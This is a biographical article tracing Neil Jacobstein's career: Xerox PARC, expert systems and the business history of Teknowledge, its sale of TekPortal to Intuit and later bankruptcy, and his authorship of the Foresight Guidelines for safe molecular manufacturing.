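# The career of Neil Jacobstein, from Teknowledge to Singularity University

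## Education, Xerox PARC and the expert systems business before 1984

Neil Jacobstein is an executive and teacher in artificial intelligence (AI). He ran Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell AI to industry, and was later president of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that teaches business leaders about fast-advancing technologies. According to his Aspen Institute profile, he has also chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nanotechnology nonprofit, since 1992.

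### Training and early research

Jacobstein came to AI from environmental science. The fullest account of his education is mediaX's *Neil Jacobstein* (2014), a biography on the site of a Stanford programme where he was later a visiting scholar. He took a bachelor's degree in environmental sciences at the University of Wisconsin and a master's in human ecology at the University of Texas. For the master's he held a US Public Health Service scholarship with NASA's Environmental Physiology Simulation Program. Another biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Neil Jacobstein, B.S. (Summa cum Laude), M.S*, places the programme at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Environmental physiology is the study of how bodies cope with their surroundings. According to the slide presentation *Environmental Physiology at the Johnson Space Center*, the work there covers pressure, breathing gases and temperature, and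 aims to keep astronauts healthy. Neither biography describes Jacobstein's part in the programme.

He also spent four years as a research associate at the Center for the Biology of Natural Systems, working on the environment and renewable energy. The biologist Barry Commoner founded the Center in 1966 at Washington University in St. Louis to promote research on ecological systems, and later moved it to Queens College in New York (Common Dreams, 2017). Commoner wrote and lectured on how environmental and energy problems are connected to economic and political ones. He was still doing so when Multinational Monitor interviewed him for *The Post-Fossil Fuel Economy* (1989).

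The biographies give no dates for this work, but the history of the institutions narrows the range. mediaX places Jacobstein's four years at both Washington University and the City University of New York, which includes Queens College. This suggests that he was on the staff when the Center moved. Commoner held his St. Louis professorship for thirty-four years, starting after the Second World War, so the move is very unlikely to have happened before 1979. If Jacobstein was there for the move, his time at the Center fell between the mid-1970s and 1984, the year he joined Teknowledge.

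At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), Jacobstein was a graduate research intern in the Learning Research Group, led by the computer scientist Alan Kay, and a consultant in the Software Concepts Group. According to *Smalltalk-80* (Goldberg and Robson, 1983), the Learning Research Group became the Software Concepts Group in 1981. If the biographies use the name the group had at the time of each role, he was an intern no later than 1981 and a consultant no earlier than that year. Kay left on sabbatical in about 1980, so an internship under him was most likely in the late 1970s.

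Kay's group was trying to make computers useful to people who were not programmers, especially children. Its main product was Smalltalk, which combined a programming language with a graphical working environment. A Smalltalk program consists of objects, each of which keeps its own data and acts only when it receives a message. Even to add 3 and 4, the system sends the message "+ 4" to the object 3. Ingalls, who wrote much of the system, gives Kay's reason for this design in *The Evolution of Smalltalk* (2020). If no part of a program depends on the insides of another, complexity grows with the number of parts rather than with the square of that number, which for 100 parts would be 10,000.

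The group tested Smalltalk in schools. In *Teaching Smalltalk*, Goldberg and Kay (1977) report that they had taught the language since the spring of 1974, and that in 1976 they put several systems in a Palo Alto middle school for courses in simulation, graphics and geometry. In 1979 the group demonstrated Smalltalk to Steve Jobs and Apple engineers. Jacobstein's biographies name the group but not the project he worked on.

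### How an expert system works

In 1984 Jacobstein entered the business of selling expert systems, which are programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts of a case.

The separation distinguishes the method from ordinary programming. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that a payroll program also contains expert knowledge about tax. But its programmers have built in one use for that knowledge, and they would have to recode it before the program could give tax advice. If the tax rules were stored separately, the same program could work out how two more deductions would change someone's pay.

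Frederick Hayes-Roth gives some small examples of rules in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, a survey he wrote at Teknowledge in about 1984. One rule is to hypothesise an oil spill if there is an oily sheen on the water. Another is to rule out a hypothesised spill if you cannot smell petroleum or feel slime. A third is to accept a hypothesis if you have ruled out all the others. An inference engine compares the IF part of each rule with the known facts, adds the THEN part to the facts when the two match, and repeats the process. A report of a sheen thus produces the hypothesis of a spill, which the engine can then test with the rule about smell.

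An engine can also work backward from a conclusion to the evidence. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and blood infections, worked this way. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and looked for rules whose THEN part concerned that goal. Each condition in the IF part then became a smaller goal. If no rule could settle a condition, the program asked the physician.

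Teknowledge (1981) printed parts of one such consultation in a sales brochure. The patient is a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis whose spinal fluid culture is not finished. When prompted to say whether he caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY instead, and MYCIN prints the rule it is working on. Five of the rule's conditions already hold: the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, no organisms showed up on the stained sample, the patient has had no neurosurgery, and he is more than ten days old. If he also caught the infection in hospital, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* with a strength of 0.75, *Klebsiella* with 0.5, and *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* with 0.3 each.

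The explanation takes the programmer little work, because the reasoning already consists of rules that a person can read. It mattered a good deal to the customer, because physicians are finally responsible for treatment and had to be able to check the advice. Later in the same session, MYCIN recommends ampicillin with gentamicin, in doses calculated from the patient's weight. When the physician asks why it left out tetracycline, the program's explanation is that this *E. coli* is probably resistant.

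The decimals are certainty factors. MYCIN's developers used a scale from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (no evidence either way) to 1 (certainly true). They are not ordinary probabilities: the four in the hospital rule add up to 1.85. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors CF₁ and CF₂, the program combines them like this:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ × (1 − CF₁)

If one rule supports *E. coli* at 0.6 and another at 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules does not affect the result. A third rule at 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9, but it never reaches 1, however many uncertain rules agree.

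Doubt about the evidence also lowers the total. If the physician is only 0.8 sure of the finding behind the rule worth 0.5, that rule contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total drops to 0.76. The arithmetic assumes that the rules use separate evidence. Two rules based on the same symptom would count it twice, so the people who write the rules have to watch for that.

Those people are the knowledge engineers, and Jacobstein became one in 1984. In the procedure Hayes-Roth sets out, the engineer picks training problems, records how the expert solves them, and writes down the expert's concepts and rules of thumb in a form the program can use. The expert then criticises the program's answers and reasoning. The engineer adds rules to meet the criticism, tries more cases, and finally tests the system on cases that are new to it. Hayes-Roth estimated that an interesting demonstration took 50 rules,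 a convincing one 250, expert competence in a narrow area 500 to 1,000, and expert competence in a whole profession about 10,000.

### Teknowledge and its first products

Teknowledge grew out of the Heuristic Programming Project, the Stanford laboratory behind much of this work. Denny Brown, who joined the company in January 1982, said in a group interview, Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), that 20 founders had formed it in 1981. A leaflet from August of that year, Teknowledge's *Knowledge Engineering Services* (1981), lists a technical staff of 20. Edward Feigenbaum, who had founded the Stanford project, was chairman of the board. Jacobstein is not on the staff list, which includes Hayes-Roth, Edward Shortliffe (the physician who developed MYCIN) and Douglas Lenat (then a professor at Stanford).

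The company first earned its money by teaching. Its cheapest offering was a one-day executive briefing at $750 a person, where Feigenbaum or Hayes-Roth told managers how to spot a suitable problem, find staff and estimate costs. According to the brochure, a project may fail if its problem is too general, and if the problem is too specific, a simpler technique may do the job for less money.

The next course was a week-long tutorial. In Teknowledge's draft timetable, the class starts designing a program for symbolic mathematics by traditional methods on Monday and turns to a rule-based version on Tuesday, so that they could compare the two approaches. Brown also remembered a five-week course modelled on the core of Stanford's master's degree in AI, and a six-month programme that at its peak had 24 people from around the world. The leaflet also advertises a 48-week course in which participants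 would build an expert system for their own employer. This course may never have run, since Brown did not mention it and his six-month programme fits the leaflet's 24-week course.

The shortage of knowledge engineers was a reason to sell training. Hayes-Roth estimated that in 1984 the United States had about 40 senior knowledge engineers, 150 others and 300 trainees. His figures are rough, and he worked for a company that gained from the shortage, but they give an idea of how small the profession was when Jacobstein joined it.

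The software also came from Stanford. MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, so Stanford researchers had removed the rules about infections and kept the rest as EMYCIN, a general-purpose shell. An engineer who added rules about faulty pumps, for example, would have a program that gave advice on pumps, with questions and explanations. In 1981 Teknowledge was offering a series of tools derived from EMYCIN, from a basic version that only ran finished knowledge bases to an advanced one that let customers add their own functions.

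According to Brown, the company reworked and extended EMYCIN as KS300, then marketed the result as S.1. S.1 borrowed a little from object-oriented programming, the style that Kay's group had developed at PARC, but Brown described it as mainly a rule-based system, "E-MYCIN with a bunch of stuff around it". Hayes-Roth listed it as a tool for industrial diagnosis and structured selection problems. A smaller product, M.1, ran on microcomputers.

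### Weaknesses of expert systems

Applications were still expensive to build with a shell. Custom systems for large companies became Teknowledge's biggest source of money in the mid-1980s. Brown told the Computer History Museum that these systems were expensive and "very human-intensive", and that much of the effort went into connecting them to the customer's other software. Customers had to invest heavily up front in an unproven technology, and only some of the projects paid off. Hayes-Roth estimated that in 1984 the United States had 70 prototypes under development, 15 systems being deployed and 10 under maintenance.

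The best-documented success was R1, later XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check customers' orders for its computers and work out how the components fitted together. Bobrow and colleagues report that it grew from about 700 rules to 3,500, with more than 50 person-years of work after the first prototype. They count some 2,500 added rules, or roughly one working week per rule. Fewer than half of these refined what the system already did; the rest covered new kinds of computer or extended the task to jobs such as laying out cables. DEC almost cancelled the project three times, partly because managers had taken the word "expert" literally and the prototype kept making mistakes.

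XCON was still worth the money. It configured over 97 percent of orders for the VAX-11 line, and Hayes-Roth cites a DEC figure of $10 million saved each year. Storing knowledge as separate rules was supposed to make changes easy, but XCON's upkeep stayed costly because rules interact. A new rule may contradict an old one or fire in a situation its author never considered, and the more rules there are, the more of them an engineer has to think about before adding another.

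Expert systems also failed in ways that a human specialist would not. Hayes-Roth, who had a commercial interest in praising them, called the systems of his day "narrow, shallow and brittle" compared with a human expert. They did not learn from experience, and they could not fall back on common sense or first principles when their rules did not cover a case. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a drug cures it. Hayes-Roth's advice on choosing problems reflects these limits. He recommended problems that an expert could solve over the telephone in three minutes to three hours, and on which experts agreed about the right answer.

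A former analyst who helped Teknowledge raise money recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that it was the most hyped of the expert-system firms and did little to solve the technical problems. He was writing with hindsight, but he had earned a large bonus from the fundraising and had no obvious motive to disparage the company.

Lenat, who worked in the field, came to a similar view. In the early 1980s he was already warning that expert systems would not scale up, because each new rule took longer to add as the number of rules grew. He also thought that developers wasted effort by starting each project from nothing, since every system needed the same millions of everyday facts. He left Stanford for MCC, a research consortium of large American companies, to write those facts down in a project called Cyc, which he thought might cut the cost of building an expert system by a factor of ten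 or even a hundred.

Peter Friedland, another of Teknowledge's founders, disagreed with him about costs when the two met again at the museum's 2018 session. In Friedland's experience, systems took less time to build as the programming environments improved. Lenat attributed much of that saving to reuse, because developers were adapting almost the same expert system to almost the same application five, ten or twenty times.

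## Running Teknowledge, 1984 to the late 2000s

Jacobstein was about 29 when he joined Teknowledge as a knowledge engineer in 1984. He became a senior knowledge engineer and then, in 1985, manager of the Research and Advanced Development Group. Hayes-Roth was vice president of the same group from April 1985, so Jacobstein was probably working for him. The two men later ran the company together. Teknowledge's *Proxy Statement* (1995), which the company sent to shareholders before a vote on directors, is the source for Jacobstein's posts up to 1993.

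### The decline of the expert systems business

In one of its reorganisations, Teknowledge split into three units. One sold software and training, one built custom systems for large companies, and one did research under government contracts. Jacobstein's group was probably the research unit or part of it. Brown told the Computer History Museum that the split was an experiment to find out which business would do best. He remembered total revenue of about $25 million a year in the mid-1980s.

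The company went public in 1986, and its market soon weakened. In the late 1980s the trade news site Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge expected to lose about $2.9 million in a year on sales of about $20.5 million, because customers were buying fewer expert system tools than it had expected. Another Tech Monitor report, which seems to be later, gave a loss of $6.7 million for a single quarter on sales of $3.8 million. Teknowledge was cutting 60 of its 200 staff and closing its direct sales operation. It blamed falling tool revenue, price competition and its spending on development and marketing.

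The custom systems unit, which had earned the most, also ran into trouble. In 1987 Teknowledge fired the unit's head, Barry Plotkin, who founded a rival company. Brown was about to join him when Teknowledge found out and walked Brown out of the building. Teknowledge later sued the new company. Brown, who was not a neutral witness, thought Plotkin's firing had crippled the custom unit.

In 1987 Jacobstein became vice president and general manager of Teknowledge's research group, by then called Research and Advanced Systems Development. In 1989 Teknowledge merged with American Cimflex, a private company from Pittsburgh. According to Brown, Cimflex wanted to go public when the market for new listings was poor, and merging with a listed company was a way around that. Teknowledge had cash but no clear plan for it. Cimflex's side took the majority of the merged company, Cimflex Teknowledge, and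 Jacobstein became head of its Knowledge Systems Division in Palo Alto.

On 20 October 1992 James Workman, a lawyer and former air-conditioning executive, became interim chairman, chief executive and president of the merged company. On 26 January 1993 Hayes-Roth replaced him as chairman and chief executive, with Jacobstein as president and chief operating officer. The proxy statement suggests that the merged company carried on and dropped "Cimflex" from its name. Its board in 1995 still included General Robert Marsh, a director of American Cimflex since 1987. Brown, who knew this part of the story only from reading, thought that Cimflex had spun Teknowledge out again.

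The new managers also started without accumulated losses on the company's books. These were reset to zero from 1 January 1993 through a quasi-reorganisation, an accounting procedure that does not require bankruptcy. Investors did not expect much of the company. In June 1994 two directors received stock options at the market price of 15 cents a share. By April 1995 the price was 23 cents, which valued the company at about $5.9 million.

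### Research for DARPA and the armed forces

Under Hayes-Roth and Jacobstein, Teknowledge relied mainly on government research. Friedland told the museum that DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, became the company's main business and that the company was very successful for a while as a member of DARPA's research teams. In *Teknowledge Corporation v. The United States*, a later case about the company's costs, Judge Wheeler (2009) found that around 1999 four of its five units worked on government contracts, mostly research and development for the Navy. Jacobstein joined a technology advisory board for the Army's simulation and training command in 1998. He and Hayes-Roth had also written about their field for other computer scientists in "The State of Knowledge-Based Systems" (*Communications of the ACM*, 1994).

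This work was steady, but the government typically repaid Teknowledge's costs and added a fixed fee, which limited the profit on each contract. Teknowledge did keep the intellectual property rights, so it could try to turn the results into products.

One line of research continued the expert systems work with more formal methods. In the job notice *fyi -- logic and semantics, Palo Alto* (2000), Teknowledge sought someone to lead projects in its Knowledge Systems unit. It wanted experience in writing theories in predicate calculus (a standard form of mathematical logic), the semantics of natural language, or building inference engines.

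The best-known result is the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which Ian Niles and Adam Pease created. An ontology is a set of definitions and logical rules that a program uses to represent what kinds of things exist and how they are related. An upper ontology covers only very general concepts needed in almost any subject, such as objects, events and time. Specialists can add the concepts of their own field under these.

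For example, an upper ontology might contain the rule that every transfer has a giver and a receiver:

Transfer(x) → there is a y and a z such that Giver(x, y) and Receiver(x, z)

Someone writing an ontology for banks then only has to add that a loan payment is a kind of transfer:

LoanPayment(x) → Transfer(x)

From these two rules, an inference engine can infer that every loan payment has a giver and a receiver, even though nobody stated it. This addresses Lenat's complaint that each expert system started from nothing. Teknowledge's *Form 10-QSB* (2007), a quarterly report to investors, also mentions a "Middle Ontology" and lists web search, problem solving and training as possible uses.

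Other projects were further from expert systems. Antivirus software usually recognised a virus by its signature, a pattern already in its database, so a new virus could get through. Teknowledge used DARPA funding to develop "safe software wrappers", which surrounded a program such as Microsoft Outlook and monitored its interactions with the rest of the computer. If someone opened an infected attachment and it issued a harmful instruction, the wrapper could block the instruction even if the virus was new.

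Jacobstein gave this as an example of how government research could lead to commercial products. In a results announcement, Teknowledge's *Form 8-K* (2003), he said the company had an email virus blocker and was preparing to license it. Four years later the company still described the wrappers as "more than a prototype and less mature than a product".

In 2004, Teknowledge began a smaller DARPA project to build a spreadsheet that could reason about concepts as well as numbers. The prototype was meant to solve problems stated in terms of things, actions, plans and constraints. The company won a second contract for it in 2006, worth $700,000, and hoped to sell it as an add-on to Excel.

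### TekPortal

Jacobstein also wanted a commercial business, and he started an eCommerce unit in 1996. Hayes-Roth resigned in November 1999, and Jacobstein became chairman, chief executive and president, according to Teknowledge's *Proxy Statement* (2003). That month he also joined the board of GlobalStake.com, a private company offering commercial property mortgages. Teknowledge owned 19.9 percent of the company.

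Also in 1999, Teknowledge began to develop TekPortal, its main commercial product. TekPortal was account aggregation software, which gathered a customer's accounts at several financial institutions into one view. Teknowledge sold it "on-premise", so a bank could run it on its own computers instead of sending customers' data to an outside service. TekPortal's users included Wells Fargo, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi and the internet bank NetBank.

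The same software could gather other kinds of information. In 2005 a customer paid for a project that used it to collect pictures from several photo websites. Teknowledge then suggested that government agencies could use it to collect images of potential terrorists, or financial and other information about "carefully selected targets". The company had always intended TekPortal for government as well as commercial customers. Between 2001 and 2005 it proposed the software in response to three government requests, but the government never bought it.

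### The patent on detecting changed files

Jacobstein is also a co-inventor of US patent 6,029,175, "Automatic Detection of Changed Files By A Network Software Agent", which addresses a common problem with stored copies of web pages. A computer can show a distant page faster if it keeps a copy nearby, in a cache. But if the owner edits the original, the reader has no way of knowing that the copy is out of date.

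The remedy is a software agent, a program that works in the background and checks whether the original has changed. When it finds a change, it can trigger a download of the current version to the cache or alert people who want to know. A bank, for example, might want its staff always to see the latest interest rates and to get a message when the rates change.

The patent has claims on both caching and alerts. Teknowledge sued Inktomi, Akamai and Cable & Wireless over caching, and Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL Time Warner over alerts. All the cases ended in settlements, the one with Microsoft in the third quarter of 2005. Teknowledge's lawyers worked for a share of the proceeds, which kept the company's costs down.

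In 2007 Teknowledge argued that the patent must be strong, because so many large companies had studied it and bought licences when Teknowledge was short of money. The settlements are weaker evidence than Teknowledge claimed, since a large company may buy a licence because a trial would cost more. A single $1 million licence sale made up almost half of Teknowledge's revenue in the first half of 2006, but the company sold no licences in the first half of 2007.

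### The 2003 forecast and the sale to Intuit

The financial software business suffered in the economic slowdown after 2001. Teknowledge's revenue fell from $17.3 million in 2001 to $11.1 million in 2002, and a profit of $0.7 million became a loss of $2.8 million. Commercial revenue fell by 60 percent and government revenue by 18 percent, so the government's share rose from 58 to 74 percent. One-off charges made up more than half of the loss. The largest was $1.2 million for GlobalStake.com, and Teknowledge now valued its stake in that company at zero.

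When Jacobstein presented these results in March 2003, he said that financial software was Teknowledge's best chance of growth and that orders for TekPortal were already picking up. He added that the company could, if necessary, survive on government research and technology licences alone. A chief executive reporting a loss has reason to sound hopeful, but Teknowledge had invested its own money in financial software. At the end of 2002, software development spending made up $4.8 million of the $8.8 million in assets on its books.

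The recovery did not come, as the company's own figures show:

| Period | Revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $17.3 million | $0.7 million profit |
| 2002 | $11.1 million | $2.8 million loss |
| January–September 2004 | $6.1 million | $1.4 million loss |
| January–September 2005 | $3.5 million | $2.2 million profit, including a $3.8 million gain from selling TekPortal |
| January–June 2006 | $2.1 million, including $1.0 million from a patent licence | $0.1 million loss |
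| January–June 2007 | $0.6 million | $0.4 million loss, despite a final $1.05 million from the TekPortal sale |

According to Teknowledge's *Form 10-QSB* (2005), the company had $161,171 in cash at the end of 2004, and its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.7 million. Nasdaq delisted its shares in 2005. On 22 August 2005, Teknowledge sold its TekPortal technology to Intuit, a maker of financial software, for $7 million. Intuit also received licences to Teknowledge's six active patents. Teknowledge kept its existing customer contracts, though it handed over most of its maintenance customers in 2006, and it could still license TekPortal for military, intelligence and homeland security work. Brown guessed at the museum's session that the Intuit deal took place in the mid- to late 1990s, but TekPortal did not exist then.

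Jacobstein was right that the financial software was valuable. Teknowledge granted stock options in 2005 at an average price of 39 cents a share. If that was close to the market price, all its shares were worth about $2.2 million, less than a third of what Intuit paid for TekPortal alone. But the growth he had forecast did not happen, and the company had to sell its most promising product to pay its debts.

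His second prediction also failed. According to Teknowledge's *Form 10-QSB* (2006), revenue in the first quarter of 2006 was $608,040, compared with $1.6 million a year earlier and an average of $4.3 million a quarter in 2001. Government research brought in $8.3 million in 2002 but only $319,000 in the first half of 2007. The company said that much of the extra defence spending after the attacks of September 2001 went directly to the wars, that agencies preferred a few large teams of contractors, and that much of the remaining money came in small awards.

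It is not clear how much of this happened under Jacobstein. He was still chairman, president and chief executive in July 2003, with a seat on the board until 2005, but it is uncertain when he left.

### The dispute over costs and the bankruptcy

Teknowledge's two businesses also interfered with each other. A government contractor can charge part of its general overheads to its contracts. Teknowledge paid most of TekPortal's development costs itself but included 31 percent of the 2001 cost in the overheads it charged to the government. It reasoned that it had designed the software for both kinds of customer. The government's auditors rejected this because no agency had bought TekPortal.

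The company sued in April 2006 to recover $285,656. It argued that the government benefited indirectly, since a successful commercial product kept the contractor in business and paid for overheads that the government would otherwise have covered. Wheeler ruled against it in January 2009 because a cost must have some connection with an actual government contract, and Teknowledge's lawyer had conceded that none of its contracts in 2001 used TekPortal.

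An appeal court agreed, in an opinion by Judge Lourie. *Ignorance of The Law* (2009), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the ruling to 3 November 2009 and adds that neither side seems to have mentioned a federal accounting standard that dealt specifically with the question, although applying it might not have changed the result.

The sum in court was small, but Teknowledge had set aside about $2.2 million in case it had to repay the government for this and other disputed overheads. In June 2007 that was more than its total assets of $1.5 million. The company had said that winning the case would let it cancel a large part of this liability.

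By then Teknowledge was close to failure. It had $486,000 in cash and had just agreed to pay a contractor $400,000 to settle a separate dispute. Some customers were reluctant to sign new contracts until its finances improved, and the company warned investors that it might not have enough money for the next nine months. It was counting on a new product, ActionWeb, which was meant to monitor security information and alert people to important changes.

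Teknowledge took longer to close than that warning suggested. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the dates in its *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings and Notice of Hearing* (2015). Teknowledge's last financial report covered the period to September 2007. On 7 October 2010, the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's remaining assets to pay its creditors. The case closed on 5 June 2013. Brown had told the museum that the bankruptcy was in December 2013, so he was probably thinking of the case's closing and got the month wrong.

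People were still trading Teknowledge's shares in May 2015. The SEC then began proceedings against the company for failing to file reports, and the company did not reply. That June, an SEC judge ordered its share registration cancelled (Elliot, 2015, *Initial Decision of Default*), and the final order followed on 6 August (SEC, 2015, *Form REVOKED*).

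## Nanotechnology and the Foresight Guidelines, from 1992

During his years at Teknowledge, Jacobstein chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM). IMM studies how to build products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision, a technology nobody has yet achieved.

### Molecular manufacturing and self-replication

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that very small machines could build things "atom by atom". The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a way to do it in 1981 and popularized the idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler, who co-founded the institute, reasoned that such machines were possible because cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated structures. He wanted to redesign proteins to make simple artificial machines, which would build better ones, leading eventually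 to "assemblers" that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow.

One assembler would be too small to make much. Suppose that it placed a million atoms a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so the assembler would need about 1.6 billion years to build it. But suppose that it could also copy itself in an hour, and that every copy did the same. After t hours the number of assemblers would be:

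N = 2ᵗ

After 40 hours there would be about a trillion, and together they could build the gram in about 13 hours.

The same doubling makes replicators dangerous, because one that escaped and could feed on living things would multiply until it ran out of food. Drexler described this possibility in his book, and it became known as "gray goo". According to Foresight, the idea put many scientists off his proposals because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible.

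### IMM and the Foresight Institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded Foresight in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, and IMM followed in 1991. In a text that appears in Live Forever Club's *Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM)*, IMM calls Foresight its "sister organization" and says that Foresight educates the public while IMM conducts and funds research. The two are separate, but they jointly funded conferences and share the copyright of the guidelines.

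The 1992 date for Jacobstein's chairmanship of IMM comes from his biographies. Foresight's documents confirm that he held the title in later years. A list of contributors to the 2007 roadmap, on Foresight's website, names him as IMM's chairman and David Forrest, a naval engineer, as its president. It also names Jacobstein as chief executive of Teknowledge, which suggests that he still held that job after 2005.

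His recorded work for IMM consists of writing, speaking and advising, not laboratory research. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk at Stanford in January 2000, Jacobstein said the technology "has not quite happened yet" and promised to cover risks that researchers did not usually discuss. Two years later he presented a paper to the White House science office with Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two of the field's main theorists. IMM gives the paper's title as "Balancing the National Nanotechnology Initiative's R&D Portfolio". The Initiative, the US government's research programme, defined nanotechnology much more broadly than Drexler did.

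### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001 and debated Drexler in print in 2003. He argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control many atoms at once, that these would not fit into so small a space, and that the atoms would stick to them.

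Drexler answered that his machines needed no such fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) guide reactions without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials assemblers were supposed to make. But Drexler's advanced designs were for machines that would work in a vacuum, holding reactive molecules in position and pressing them together.

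This reply weakens the argument from biology, because the existence of cells proves less about designs the further they move from biology. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005) made the related point that biological machines work on a different principle from large mechanical ones, because inside a cell inertia is almost negligible and random molecular motion constantly shakes everything.

Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the question, and the Academy held a workshop in Washington on 9–11 February 2005. According to the agenda in the Academy's *A Matter of Size* (2006), Drexler gave the overview and Jacobstein spoke for IMM in the last session, "Impacts and Implications". The review committee included Peter Diamandis, who later co-founded Singularity University.

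The committee first considered self-assembly, in which molecules join without outside direction, as water molecules do in a snowflake. Manufacturers already use it for materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so it fails for complicated products. For example, if each part had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about 37 percent of products with a million parts would be perfect. With ten million parts, only about one in 22,000 would be.

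Molecular manufacturing would therefore need machines that control each step, with very few errors, high speed and almost no wasted energy. The National Research Council, which carried out the review for the Academy, found some encouraging experiments, such as one in 2004 in which researchers placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But it found no experimental demonstration of many of the key ideas, and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could link their theories to experiments. The committee did not call the machines impossible, so its report was not a victory for Smalley, but it gave Drexler's supporters little help.

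Foresight had also recognised that the field lacked a path from existing laboratory work to its goal. From 2005 to 2007 it worked with the research organisation Battelle on *Productive Nanosystems: A Technology Roadmap*. The plan was to start with self-assembling DNA and proteins, use them to build simple machines, and progress to desk-sized factories. The participants' list in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) includes Jacobstein among those who provided material, but does not specify his contribution.

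### Origins of the guidelines

Jacobstein's main contribution to nanotechnology is the Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for molecular manufacturing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces earlier discussion of such rules to *Engines of Creation* and to later work by Forrest, who suggested that interested parties could agree on standards for safe designs.

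Foresight and IMM held a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999 to draft the rules. The twelve participants included Jacobstein, Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Jacobstein led further discussions that May and November.

The group was still debating whether the draft was ready to publish when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy wanted researchers to give up technologies that could replicate themselves. Foresight invited him to its next workshop, where he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. Jacobstein worked the comments into version 3.7, which Foresight then put on the web.

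| Version | Date | Who worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | June 2000 | Merkle and Jacobstein revised the text after a critical review by Freitas |
| 4 | 2004 | Jacobstein rewrote it as scorecards; Reynolds edited it and Drexler reviewed it |
| 5 | October 2005 | Jacobstein wrote it; Freitas and Forrest reviewed it in detail |
| 6 | April 2006 | Jacobstein is the only named author; Forrest, Peterson and others commented |

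Jacobstein's biography at the Lifeboat Foundation calls him a coauthor of the guidelines. *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines new version released*, Foresight's announcement of the last version, calls him the "primary Guidelines author". The version history supports both descriptions, since a group agreed on the first rules and Jacobstein did most of the writing from 2004.

### Rules against accidents

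The central rule in version 3.7 of the guidelines, on the Foresight Institute site, is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The text gives several ways to achieve this.

Designers can make a device depend on an artificial fuel or a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that a device that escapes stops when its supply runs out. They can also broadcast the building instructions from outside instead of storing them on the device, so that a device beyond the transmitter's range has no instructions to follow. A built-in termination date limits how long a stray device can work. If the control signals run through the whole device, a piece that breaks off cannot work independently.

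These controls could still fail if replicators evolved. Bacteria often survive a small copying error in their DNA, and occasionally the error lets them live on something new. A replicator might lose its need for the vitamin in the same way. The guidelines therefore require any device that carries its own blueprint to encrypt it, so that a single copying error turns the whole decoded plan into nonsense. A faulty copy then cannot build anything, so there are no working variants for natural selection to act on.

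Replicating systems should also keep audit trails. These do not prevent an accident, but they help investigators find out where a device came from.

Jacobstein (2006) argued in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that several layers of such controls could make replicators "arbitrarily safe". If three controls each failed once in a thousand cases, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion. But the failures might not be independent, because one design mistake could disable several controls at once. Nobody can measure the failure rates of machines that do not exist, either.

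### Manufacturing without replicators

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing did not need free-standing replicators. Specialised machines fixed inside a factory would be simpler and more efficient. Such a machine would be harmless outside the factory, and the guidelines compare it to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

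Merkle had described how a factory of this kind could make large objects. The smallest machines make tiny blocks, the next smallest join these into larger blocks, and so on. If each stage joined eight cubes into one twice as wide, 30 stages would turn blocks one nanometre across into a product about a metre across.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from serious issues such as competition between states. The paper also raised a question about the guidelines, since many of their rules concerned machines that manufacturers had no reason to build. Jacobstein accepted the argument. In version 4, the preferred option is to manufacture without self-replicating machines, and the rules for such machines apply only if someone builds them anyway.

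Later work supports the change. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) considers accidental gray goo very unlikely because nobody would accidentally design a machine that could copy itself from the elements found in living things, so the remaining risk is deliberate misuse.

### The scorecards

Version 4 of the guidelines, also on the Foresight Institute site, turned the rules into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Jacobstein took the idea from quality-control programmes, where self-assessment was becoming common. Users score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item, with a maximum of 40 points each for professionals and companies, and 55 for governments.

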